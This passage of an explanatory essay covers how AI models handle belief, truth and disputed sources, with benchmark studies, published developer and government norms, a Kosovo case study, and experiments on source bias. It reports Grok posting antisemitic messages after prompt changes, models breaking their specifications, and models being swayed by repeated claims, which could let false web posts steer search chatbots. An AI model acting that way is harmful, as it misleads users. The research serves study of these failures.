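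Questions about the user's beliefs were harder. The typical question has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the reference answer is always yes. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the claim instead of confirming that the user believed it.

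Newer models correctly attributed false beliefs to people such as James or Mary 95% of the time, compared with 62.6% when the belief was stated in the first person ("I"). This makes it unlikely that the models lack the concept of a false belief. More plausibly, developers have trained them to correct users' mistakes, and they do so even when the user has asked something else.

The models also had trouble with the word "know". On most accounts of knowledge, nobody can know something false, but when a speaker claimed to know a falsehood, the models rarely pointed out the contradiction. Instead, they either checked the claim or rejected it without commenting on the word.

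Developers have since replaced the models in that study. In August 2026, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* reported results for ten open models, including four from the newer Qwen 3.5 family. It used KaBLE's sentences but tried 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, but with "I seriously doubt", models did 14 points better on false claims. Models that agreed that a user was 80% confident of a false claim often refused to agree that she was 100% confident.

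The team then added an instruction that either required or forbade fact-checking. The table shows how often the models correctly confirmed what the user had said about a false claim.

| What the user said | No added instruction | Told to fact-check | Told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
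| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The researchers conclude that models can mostly do the task but confuse it with another. Their analysis of the models' written reasoning supports this. When the model checked the facts in its reasoning, it answered correctly on 25.1% of the false claims, compared with 75.8% when it didn't. Reducing how much the models attended to the claim while answering helped one model noticeably and the others little or not at all.

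These results show that the weakness persisted in some open models from 2026. The team didn't test any of the best closed models, so the results are not evidence of how those models behave now.

KaBLE's own reference answers are also open to question. People rarely tell someone what they believe and then ask whether they believe it, so a model might reasonably interpret the question as asking whether the claim is true. In the original study, changing the question to "Do I really believe" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. In ordinary English, "really" can invite a person to think again. KaBLE's only options are yes, no and undeterminable, which rules out a helpful reply such as "Yes, you said you believe that, but it isn't true." Even so, "no" is wrong, because it tells the user something false about her own beliefs.

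### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A model can get every reference answer right and still lack the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Psychologists call the match between a test and what it claims to measure construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences.

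Over three-quarters of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness" in a model. At least 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as the reference, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only about half gave any evidence that they measured what they claimed to measure.

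Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that many benchmarks borrow from. Its contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score may therefore not predict how it does on problems with large numbers, even though every reference answer is correct. Bean and colleagues also think GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is generally a good test of school arithmetic. Its score becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of logical reasoning.

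One way to check whether a test is valid is to compare its scores with those from other tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), several tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models similarly and agree with one another more than with tests of something else. This comparison can reveal a test that measures the wrong thing, but not a mistake that all the tests share. If every test of farming knowledge came from the same textbooks, the scores would agree closely without showing whether a model knows about wet clover in a particular valley.

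The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and many of the best-known benchmarks come from companies. Its expert reviewers also didn't always agree. For 46 articles that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

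### Keeping the disagreement

Benchmarks usually handle such disagreement by taking the majority answer and discarding the rest. Suppose 100 people read that two children are playing in a river, and 51 of them say it follows that the children are wet. The reference answer becomes "yes", as it would if all 100 had agreed. A model that gives "yes" a 100% probability and a model that gives it 51% both count as correct.

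A test can preserve information about how people disagreed by scoring a model against the share who gave each answer. If *p* is the share of people who said yes and *q* is the model's probability of yes, one simple penalty is (*q* − *p*)². When 51% of people said yes, a model that is certain of yes gets a penalty of (1 − 0.51)², or about 0.24, and a model that gives yes a probability of 0.51 gets 0.

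For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 judgements on each of 4,645 items from existing tests of everyday inference. People disagreed substantially on many of the items. The models of the time were nearly perfect where people agreed but barely better than guessing where they didn't, and they were poor at predicting how opinion would divide. Those models are long out of date, but the disagreement among people still matters because the original tests had given each item a single correct answer.

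Another approach keeps track of who disagreed. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual rater would judge an online comment. Whoever runs the system still decides whose judgment counts, but has to do so openly by choosing the make-up of a jury, for example how many of its members belong to the group that a comment is about. When content moderators and others with relevant experience chose their own juries, 14% of the decisions changed.

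Bean and colleagues likewise recommend measures that preserve the variation in subjective judgements, along with checks on whether groups of raters differ. Shares of opinion are a good reference when the question is how people understand a sentence or what they find offensive, because the test is meant to measure people's reactions. They are a bad reference for factual questions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If 30 people in 100 think it does, a test shouldn't reward a model for giving that a 30% chance. The training loss already rewards that kind of matching.

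Disagreement among experts falls between these cases. When ten doctors who have read the same studies split six to four over a treatment, the split is good evidence that the answer is uncertain, though it doesn't show what the treatment does. A patient would want to know about that uncertainty, but a model that mentioned it would lose marks if the answer key recorded only the majority's choice.

### Whether a test needs settled answers

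The obvious defence of current practice is that a test needs settled answers. If graders could decide case by case which answers were correct, a developer could dispute every question its model got wrong, and nobody could compare this year's scores with last year's. A fixed answer key lets other people rerun the test and find its mistakes. The audits depended on this, since FutureHouse could contradict the exam's official answers only because they were fixed.

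This defence is strong where the answer was settled before anyone wrote the test, as with the product of two numbers or the boiling point of ethanol at a given pressure. Such questions are a small part of knowledge, but that doesn't matter much as long as people draw conclusions only about questions of that kind.

The defence is weaker when a test's makers choose one side of a dispute as the correct answer. A fixed key makes scores repeatable whether or not its answers are true. The defence also doesn't support broad conclusions from narrow tests. A model's SimpleQA score is evidence about how well it handles short, stable facts, but it is little help to a farmer deciding whether to trust the model about his pasture.

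Many questions that look unsettled can be reworded to have a settled answer. MMLU, for example, includes moral questions about what is clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". People can object to the choice of country, but the question states it. Similarly, "When should a child have the measles vaccine?" has different answers in different countries, but a question about when Finland's current schedule gives the first dose has only one. A test could also ask what each side in a scientific dispute claims, and give credit for saying that the dispute is open.

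Rewording can't fix every question. Nobody can write a reference answer about the low field without asking someone who has farmed it, and an answer key for one valley is useless in the next. A benchmark maker could have local farmers judge a model's advice about their own land. This would cost far more than collecting exam papers, and the scores would be harder to compare, but it would test knowledge that none of the five benchmarks covers.

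## What developers and governments write down about truth and neutrality

An answer key covers only the questions on its test. For other questions, some developers publish general rules about how their models should handle facts, disputes and doubt, and governments have started to write such rules too.

Whether Kosovo is a state is a good test case, because a model can get every fact about its recognition right and still have to choose between "yes", "no" and "it's disputed". Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. More than 100 countries recognize it, including the United States and all but five EU members. Serbia, Russia and China don't, and Kosovo has no seat in the United Nations. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that the declaration hadn't broken international law, but it didn't rule on whether Kosovo was a state. Lawyers also disagree about what makes a state.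 Some say a territory needs only a population and a working government that can deal with other states, while others say it becomes a state only when other states recognize it.

### How a written rule reaches a model

The quickest way to give a model a rule is to put it in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer can change the rule within minutes.

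Training a rule into the weights takes longer. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. It then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and the developer uses those judgements to train a reward model. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model learns the text of the rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. Anthropic says on its research blog that such written rules also guide the people who compare answers for preference training.

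### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mostly gives the model direct instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the February 2025 version's rules on truth. The model should assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and not lie. On contested topics, OpenAI wants the model to describe the significant views fairly and give more attention to those with better evidence.

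These rules have "user-level" authority, which makes them defaults. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the order of authority since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, and nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. But OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override most of the Model Spec. A student preparing for a debate can therefore ask for a one-sided case for Kosovo's independence.

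The 2025 text also ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking requires more caution than most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. But it has no numbers, so it doesn't set a threshold for answering or determine whether 60% confidence is enough.

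In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "Why did the United Nations admit Kosovo?", and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An earlier update allowed models to treat output from tools such as search engines as having implicit authority in some cases. This is authority to give instructions, which differs from epistemic authority. A model can follow a web page's instructions for filling in a form without treating the page's other claims as true.

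Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation and judgement than on fixed rules. Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

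Anthropic also wants Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. It says truth-seeking can require disagreeing with experts, so expert consensus is strong evidence but not conclusive. Claude should generally trust a well-established software tool unless it shows signs of being faulty, and be sceptical of low-quality websites. Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages of training, and that Claude helps by writing practice conversations and ranking answers according to the text.

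xAI, the developer of Grok, has relied more visibly on system prompts. It began publishing them in May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies on the social network X, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to the prompt. Versions from that year told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and to look for sources representing all parties to a dispute. One version also told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. None of these lines covers how to express uncertainty.

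The three companies differ most over expert and established sources. OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to judge sources by the evidence, while xAI's 2025 prompts told its model to start out suspicious of news organizations. A model can't visit Kosovo, so it has to rely on somebody's testimony about events there. Some suspicion of news organizations is healthy, because they make mistakes and take sides, but it isn't a reason to trust anonymous posts more.

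### What governments require

In July 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

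The order describes DEI in detail but gives no general test for what else counts as an ideological dogma. Its ban on building in judgements also covers only deliberate choices. A developer who accidentally trained a model on state-scripted news, like the articles Waight and colleagues used to train Llama, wouldn't violate this ban, although the model's answers might still break the truth-seeking principle.

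In memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and its acceptable uses, along with a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for further information, such as details about system prompts or tests for bias. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for shutting the system down.

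Officials therefore judge compliance largely from documents and complaints, without an official set of questions and answers. One advantage is that the government doesn't write an answer key for history or science. But when the standard is vague and a contract is at stake, a vendor has a reason to guess which answers officials would dislike.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must take steps to make their models' output more accurate and reliable, and to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Generated content must also uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert state power, damage the country's image or undermine national unity.

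In China, providers whose services could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and register their algorithms. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. The second set must include questions on China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by making its model avoid politics. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

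The Chinese assessment works much like a benchmark, with question banks and pass rates, but an accurate answer fails if officials consider it harmful to national unity, however strong the evidence for it.

### One question under five texts

The table applies each text to the question "Is Kosovo an independent state?" These are interpretations, and the people who wrote the texts might read them differently.

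| Text | What it would ask for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Say who recognizes Kosovo and who doesn't, describe the main views fairly, and argue for one side if the user wants that |
| Anthropic's constitution | Give the same facts in neutral terms, correct clear errors, and don't volunteer an opinion on what Kosovo's status should be |
| xAI's 2025 prompts | Look for sources from all parties, including Serbia and Kosovo, and discount opinions in the media |
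| The US order | Give accurate facts and acknowledge real uncertainty, without a hidden partisan judgement from the developer |
| China's rules | Be accurate, but avoid anything that could threaten China's own unity, such as a comparison between Kosovo and Taiwan |

None of these requirements determines how a model should begin its answer when asked whether Kosovo is a country. "Yes, though some countries dispute it" and "Its status is disputed" can introduce the same facts, and a developer could defend either as neutral. Even a model that avoids the question has to call Kosovo something, such as a country or a territory. The United States officially recognizes Kosovo, but the US order leaves unclear whether a chatbot at an American embassy should treat that position as a neutral fact.

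### How three chatbots answered

*When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which the fact-checking outlet Hibrid.info tested real products on questions of this kind. Mehmeti led the team, which wrote 100 prompts on Kosovo, the Western Balkans and comparable disputes elsewhere, such as Crimea and Cyprus. They put each prompt to ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice in a new chat, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They checked the answers for accuracy, measured how similar in meaning they were, and interviewed experts to help interpret the results.

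Most of the answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best and often gave similarly worded answers, especially on Kosovo and the region. Alice refused or evaded more questions, and its wording and emphasis differed more often from theirs.

The United States recognizes Kosovo and China doesn't, so the resemblance between ChatGPT and DeepSeek counts against the idea that a chatbot repeats its home country's foreign policy. But a similarity score can miss the point in dispute, since "Kosovo is a state" and "Kosovo is not a state" differ by one word. Mehmeti doesn't quote the answers on Kosovo, so readers can't tell how the two chatbots dealt with the dispute.

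The team also asked three sensitive questions from six Western Balkan countries. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave fairly stable answers. Every prompt was in English, but Alice answered in Russian in some countries, refused in others and sometimes mixed languages. Moving to another country doesn't retrain a model, so these differences probably came from something that happens when a user sends a question, such as a filter or a setting based on location, though random sampling could also explain some of them.

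The study can't separate the effect of training data from that of instructions, because the team compared only finished products, each of which combines its own training text, post-training, system prompt and filters. A researcher could measure the effect of instructions by running a single model under different system prompts, and the effect of data by adapting Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama. Mehmeti doesn't claim to have found deliberate manipulation, and says the study doesn't establish coordination between developers and political actors.

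### Why ignoring the source is also a policy

Company and government texts emphasize objectivity, which many people would take to mean judging an argument without regard to who made it. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that this rule is less neutral than it looks. He was responding to his own experiments, covered in the next section, in which models rated the same argument differently depending on its supposed author. The obvious remedy would be to apply the rule and make models ignore the author.

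A rule to ignore the speaker's expertise and motives works when the reader can check everything, as with a proof, which is valid whoever wrote it. But a model usually can't check what users and documents tell it, so it has to treat most of what it reads as testimony. The speaker's expertise and motives are then part of the evidence, and the rule discards them.

Loi is especially interested in costly signals, statements that work against the speaker's own interests. One of his examples is a tobacco executive who acknowledges health risks. Suppose that a new tobacco product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. An executive would call it dangerous 10% of the time if it were, and 1% of the time if it weren't. An anti-smoking campaigner would do so 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, each statement multiplies the odds that the product is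 dangerous by the ratio of the two chances:

executive: 0.10/0.01 = 10

campaigner: 0.90/0.60 = 1.5

With these invented numbers, the executive's statement raises the probability of danger from 50% to 91%, and the campaigner's raises it to 60%, even if both use the same words. A reader who ignored the source could not treat the two statements differently.

The extra credit depends on the quotation being genuine. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone invented it, and would have done so whether or not the product was dangerous. The ratio for the executive becomes

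(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 2.4,

and the probability of danger rises only to 71%. Loi therefore says that testimony against interest is only sometimes more credible. The speaker must really have said it, and it must have cost him something that gives a reason to trust him. People also concede small points in order to persuade, so an apparent sacrifice may be a sales technique.

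He wants a model to judge three things separately: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the source said it. If a Serbian minister reportedly calls for recognizing Kosovo, a model may reasonably doubt the report, but that doubt is no reason to call the argument weak.

### Two designs for an epistemic constitution

Loi proposes that developers write an "epistemic constitution", a set of explicit norms for how a model forms and expresses beliefs, and contrasts two kinds. A "Platonic" constitution assumes that someone already knows what correct reasoning looks like. It requires the model to meet that standard and, by default, to ignore the source of a claim. A "Liberal" constitution, in a sense unrelated to party politics, sets out procedures that let people with different views reason together, and allows the model to consider a claim's source if it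 can justify doing so.

The Liberal design rests on a test adapted from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Under this test, a policy for forming beliefs is acceptable if nobody who wants to sustain shared, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject it. Loi derives eight principles from the test.

| Principle | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Make its stated reasons, evidence and judgements about sources open to inspection |
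| Costly signal crediting | Give a statement more weight when it really cost the speaker something and the cost is a reason to trust it |
| Challenge-responsiveness | Answer objections with reasons instead of dropping the claim or just repeating it |
| Revisability | Change its approach for good reasons, but not because of social pressure alone |
| Calibration | Neither overstate its certainty nor hedge more than the uncertainty warrants |
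| Provenance | Show whether a claim comes from training, inference, the conversation or a search |
| Representation fairness | Describe each side of a dispute in a way that its members would recognize |
| Gaming resistance | Keep its judgements stable when someone frames the same question differently |

He adds four things for the model to consider when it depends on testimony: the position one would expect the source to take, what the source lost by departing from it, which parts of the claim the model can check itself, and who is in a position to know. The model has to infer the expected position from the source's actual record and commitments. If it relied on stereotypes, it would give some groups' testimony less weight for bad reasons, which is close to what Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

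A careful Platonist could reply that her constitution can include rules about sources, such as giving more weight to admissions against interest. Loi accepts that this is possible but thinks the list of rules would never end, because the risk of disagreeing with one's own side differs between parties, countries and institutions. This is a good argument against relying on rules alone but a weaker one against having them, since courts still write rules of evidence even though people also judge in context.

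The flexibility of the Liberal design makes it much harder to audit. Two models could follow the same principles and reach different conclusions, which Loi considers appropriate, so an auditor would have to decide whether each model's reasoning was reasonable instead of counting correct answers. Scanlon's test also doesn't specify who counts as a participant in shared inquiry. A government that bans certain views could say it is protecting inquiry from people who want to wreck it, and somebody would have to judge that claim before applying the test.

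### Google DeepMind's proposal

Loi concentrates on how a model reasons. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research cover more of what surrounds the model. They discuss systems that pursue knowledge with little supervision and change what people can find out, for example by writing news reports or running experiments. They want such systems to have three properties.

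The first property is competence that outsiders can verify. A system should distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, explain why a debate exists, and recognize a firm scientific consensus even when a small minority loudly disagrees. The second property the team wants is falsifiability, which means that a system gives its evidence in a form others can check and says what would prove it wrong. The third is virtues such as honesty, humility and a willingness to revise beliefs. If asked about Kosovo, a system with these properties might say that the facts about its recognition are settled, that the dispute is partly about what makes a state, and that Kosovo's admission to the United Nations would change the system's answer.

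Marchal and colleagues also propose protections outside the model. These include signed records of who made a piece of content and with whose permission, and "knowledge sanctuaries", which are human-vetted collections maintained by libraries, universities and cultural organizations. They suggest interfaces could also mark claims from peer-reviewed consensus differently from claims drawn from blogs.

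Loi and the DeepMind team both want reasons that other people can challenge. The markers and sanctuaries give more weight to certified sources than Loi's principles do, which makes them easier to use but again raises the question of who certifies. The farmer's advice about wet clover would probably get the marker for blogs. The team's partial answer is that communities should have a say in how AI systems represent their knowledge.

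Both proposals also depend on explanations that current models can't reliably give. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be a justification made up afterwards. Loi likewise distinguishes a model's stated reasons from the computation that produced its answer. Tracing a claim to its source is also difficult, because training mixes millions of pages into the same weights.

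### Whether explicit norms centralize power over belief

If one company's rules decide how a very popular chatbot treats disputed claims, that company has unusual influence over what people believe. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to education, where students ask chatbots whether they have understood something and what to learn next. A student who disagrees with a teacher can ask another teacher or consult a textbook, and the school can correct the teacher's mistake. A chatbot's answers involve similar judgements outside any such system, and the company that runs it has the final say even if it consults experts.

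But a company that writes nothing down has the same power, because it still chooses the filters, raters and benchmarks. Outsiders also find it harder to object, because they can't see those choices. Publishing the norms doesn't create the centralization, but it can make the power easier to use, because anyone who can put pressure on the company, including a government, then knows which sentence they want changed.

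Publishing the norms doesn't give outsiders power over them either, since a company can read every objection and change nothing. OpenAI says it revised parts of its Spec in September 2025 in response to public input, but it decided which suggestions to accept. Marchal and colleagues think the legitimacy of such norms may depend on public participation rather than directives from developers.

Li and colleagues propose, more concretely, that teachers and other experts maintain a public map of concepts. The map would show which ideas a student needs before others and which misconceptions are common, and each entry would list its contributors and evidence. A shared "trunk" would hold what the community agrees on, and "branches" would allow different approaches. A history course could put the dates on which countries recognized Kosovo in the trunk, and the Serbian and Kosovar accounts of the war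 in branches. Somebody would still have to decide whether the trunk calls Kosovo a state, but the people who decided would be named, and there would be a procedure for changing their decision.

### Whether a written norm governs behaviour

A published rule matters only if the model follows it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents the Spec as a public framework for how models should behave. It says the Spec is partly a target to train towards and test against, not a claim that its models already behave this way.

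*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models on 300,000 generated scenarios in which they had to trade one principle off against another. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of them. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Spec. In the scenarios that divided the models most, all five broke the Spec 5 to 13 times as often as in the other scenarios.

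Part of the problem was in the Spec's text, where the researchers found principles that directly conflict. A user who demands a one-word answer about Kosovo creates such a conflict, since one word can't describe several views fairly. The team chose difficult scenarios, so the results don't show how often models break the Spec in ordinary use. OpenAI has also since replaced the models it offered in 2025.

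Other parts of training can also work against a written norm. The Spec calls for models to express uncertainty, but rewards biased against hedging may train them to express too little.

Written instructions can also change behaviour too much. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI traced this to outdated instructions that had become active again, including instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was replying to. xAI said it found the cause by testing the instructions, and it removed them. Outsiders couldn't rerun those tests on the same system, so the explanation rests on the company's own account. If this account is right, a few sentences greatly changed what Grok said, in a way xAI says it didn't intend.

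## Which sources models believe when sources disagree

A chatbot that searches the web often has two contradictory pages in its prompt, and written rules like those in the previous section rarely settle which page it should follow. Researchers can measure what it does through source attribution, which means telling the model who made a claim. They change the name attached to the same claim and see whether the answer changes. The name may well matter, since models learn cues about sources in training.

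### Invented facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting facts where the source was the only reason to prefer one answer. They took 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other entities, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. They then made 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts by changing one detail at a time, such as a birth date, to something equally plausible.

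Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed, for example about whether a woman was married or widowed, and asked the model to choose. The team attributed the tables to invented sources: government offices such as a civil registry, newspapers with typical names, private individuals, or social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. With a real newspaper, a model might have reacted to the paper's politics. They measured the effect of the sources as

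source preference = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A. Suppose a model gives "married" a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. The probability rises to 0.75 when the "married" table comes from a civil registry and the "widowed" table from a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is then 0.20. The subtraction removes any leaning towards "married" that the model had anyway. The team also showed every pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first table wouldn't look like a preference, and averaged the results.

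All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect. Most models slightly preferred women, whereas some studies of people have found more trust in men.

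The team then asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 cases (15 comparisons for each of 13 models), the direct answers showed a stronger preference in the same direction as the model's earlier choices, but in 38 they significantly reversed the earlier preference. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B had sided with younger people over older ones when facts conflicted, but chose the older ones as more credible when asked. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore an unreliable way to learn which ones it follows.

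The most sensible answer to many of these questions would have been that nobody can tell. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10% when neither table had a source. Naming the sources made little difference for most models, and the ranking stayed the same for 11 of the 13.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of them reasoned in writing before choosing. Newer models may behave differently, especially if they can reason first and recognize that there is too little evidence. All the prompts were in English, and other languages might produce a different ranking.

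### Saying it twice

The models' preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues paired a table from a government office with the same conflicting claim from social media in three arrangements.

| Rival claim in the prompt | Average shift in source preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
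| Two copies of one table, from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 points | Government |

A large enough group of independent users could reasonably outweigh the registry. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the registry is right 80% of the time and each user is right 60% of the time. The registry's answer gets odds of 4 to 1 from the registry, and the other answer gets odds of 1.5 to 1 from each user who disagrees. Because the users are independent, their odds multiply, so two users give 2.25 to 1, which is too little to outweigh the registry, and four give about 5 to 1, which is enough. A second copy of the claim from the same user shouldn't change the odds.

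The models gave a second copy almost as much weight as a second source. They gave the second source little weight when the prompt just listed both sources' names above one table, although that is the same evidence as two separate tables. So they seem to respond mostly to repeated text. Psychologists have found something similar in people, who tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. For a chatbot with web search, this means someone could make a false claim more convincing by posting it on several sites.

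Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The team therefore trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to minimize

L = 0.2 · D(original, no repeat ‖ copy, no repeat) + 0.8 · D(original, no repeat ‖ copy, repeat),

where D is the measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), from the section on predicting text. The first term keeps the copy close to the original model on ordinary prompts, and the second trains it to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original would answer without the repeat.

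The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 when a government table conflicted with a table that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the effect generalized to new kinds of source. But the method preserves whatever ranking of sources a model already has, even a bad one.

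The team points out that deleting duplicates before the model reads them would also have worked here. But copies on the web are rarely exact, and a program that deleted similar pages without checking their sources could throw away genuine confirmation.

### Who says it, and whether one would expect it

People ask models to assess political arguments as well as facts like those in a registry's table. For *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, nine with a supposed author and one without, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

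When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. When the author was given as "a person from China", all four models agreed less. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, of 6.2 points across all topics and 24.4 points on international politics.

In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement by Grok 2 that called for recognizing Taiwan as an independent state. The rating was 85% when the author was given as "a person" and 0% when the author was given as "a person from China". The reasoning it generated for the 0% rating was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. There is no correct level of agreement with a political opinion, but the text was the same both times, so its merits can't explain the difference.

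Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias. Loi thinks the Taiwan case suggests a narrower reaction to the mismatch between the author and the position. The ratings on Gaza give this some support, because DeepSeek's agreement there was slightly higher for statements attributed to Chinese people. Alternatively, any mention of China may lead DeepSeek to apply the Chinese government's position. When the researchers attributed a similar statement on Taiwan to DeepSeek itself, the model's agreement fell from 50% to 0%.

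Loi tested the effect of a mismatch in a study whose plan he published before collecting the data. He used two short, opposing arguments on each of three topics: American AI policy, Germany's limit on government debt and Swiss nuclear energy. He attributed each argument to organizations that, with one exception, he had chosen for their opposing positions. Five chat models and one specialised evaluation system rated the arguments' strength from 0 to 1, each time in a separate conversation, and produced 2,976 usable ratings.

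The figures he puts first come from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. CODEPINK is an anti-war group, and College Republicans is a conservative student organization.

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For AI policy based on national security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.281 |
| For AI policy based on civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

If GPT-6 Sol gave College Republicans a fixed bonus, the difference would be the same in both rows. If one argument were simply better, its score would rise by the same amount for both groups. But the two differences are 0.301 apart (all differences are calculated from unrounded figures), which these explanations can't produce, either separately or together. The effect of the name must therefore depend on the argument it is attached to.

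Loi didn't collect ratings of the arguments with no source attached, so his study doesn't prove that models punish unexpected sources. GPT-6 Sol may have marked the security argument down when it was attributed to CODEPINK, or up when it was attributed to College Republicans. For the same reason, the study can't show whether models give extra credit to people who argue against their own side, which Loi thinks they sometimes should.

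Mismatch is a plausible explanation for the large gap, but the two groups also differ in how well known they are and what they know about security. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed a difference between two German organizations on the same side of the debt debate, which a simple rule about sides can't explain. GPT-4o showed only small effects in every comparison Loi tried with it.

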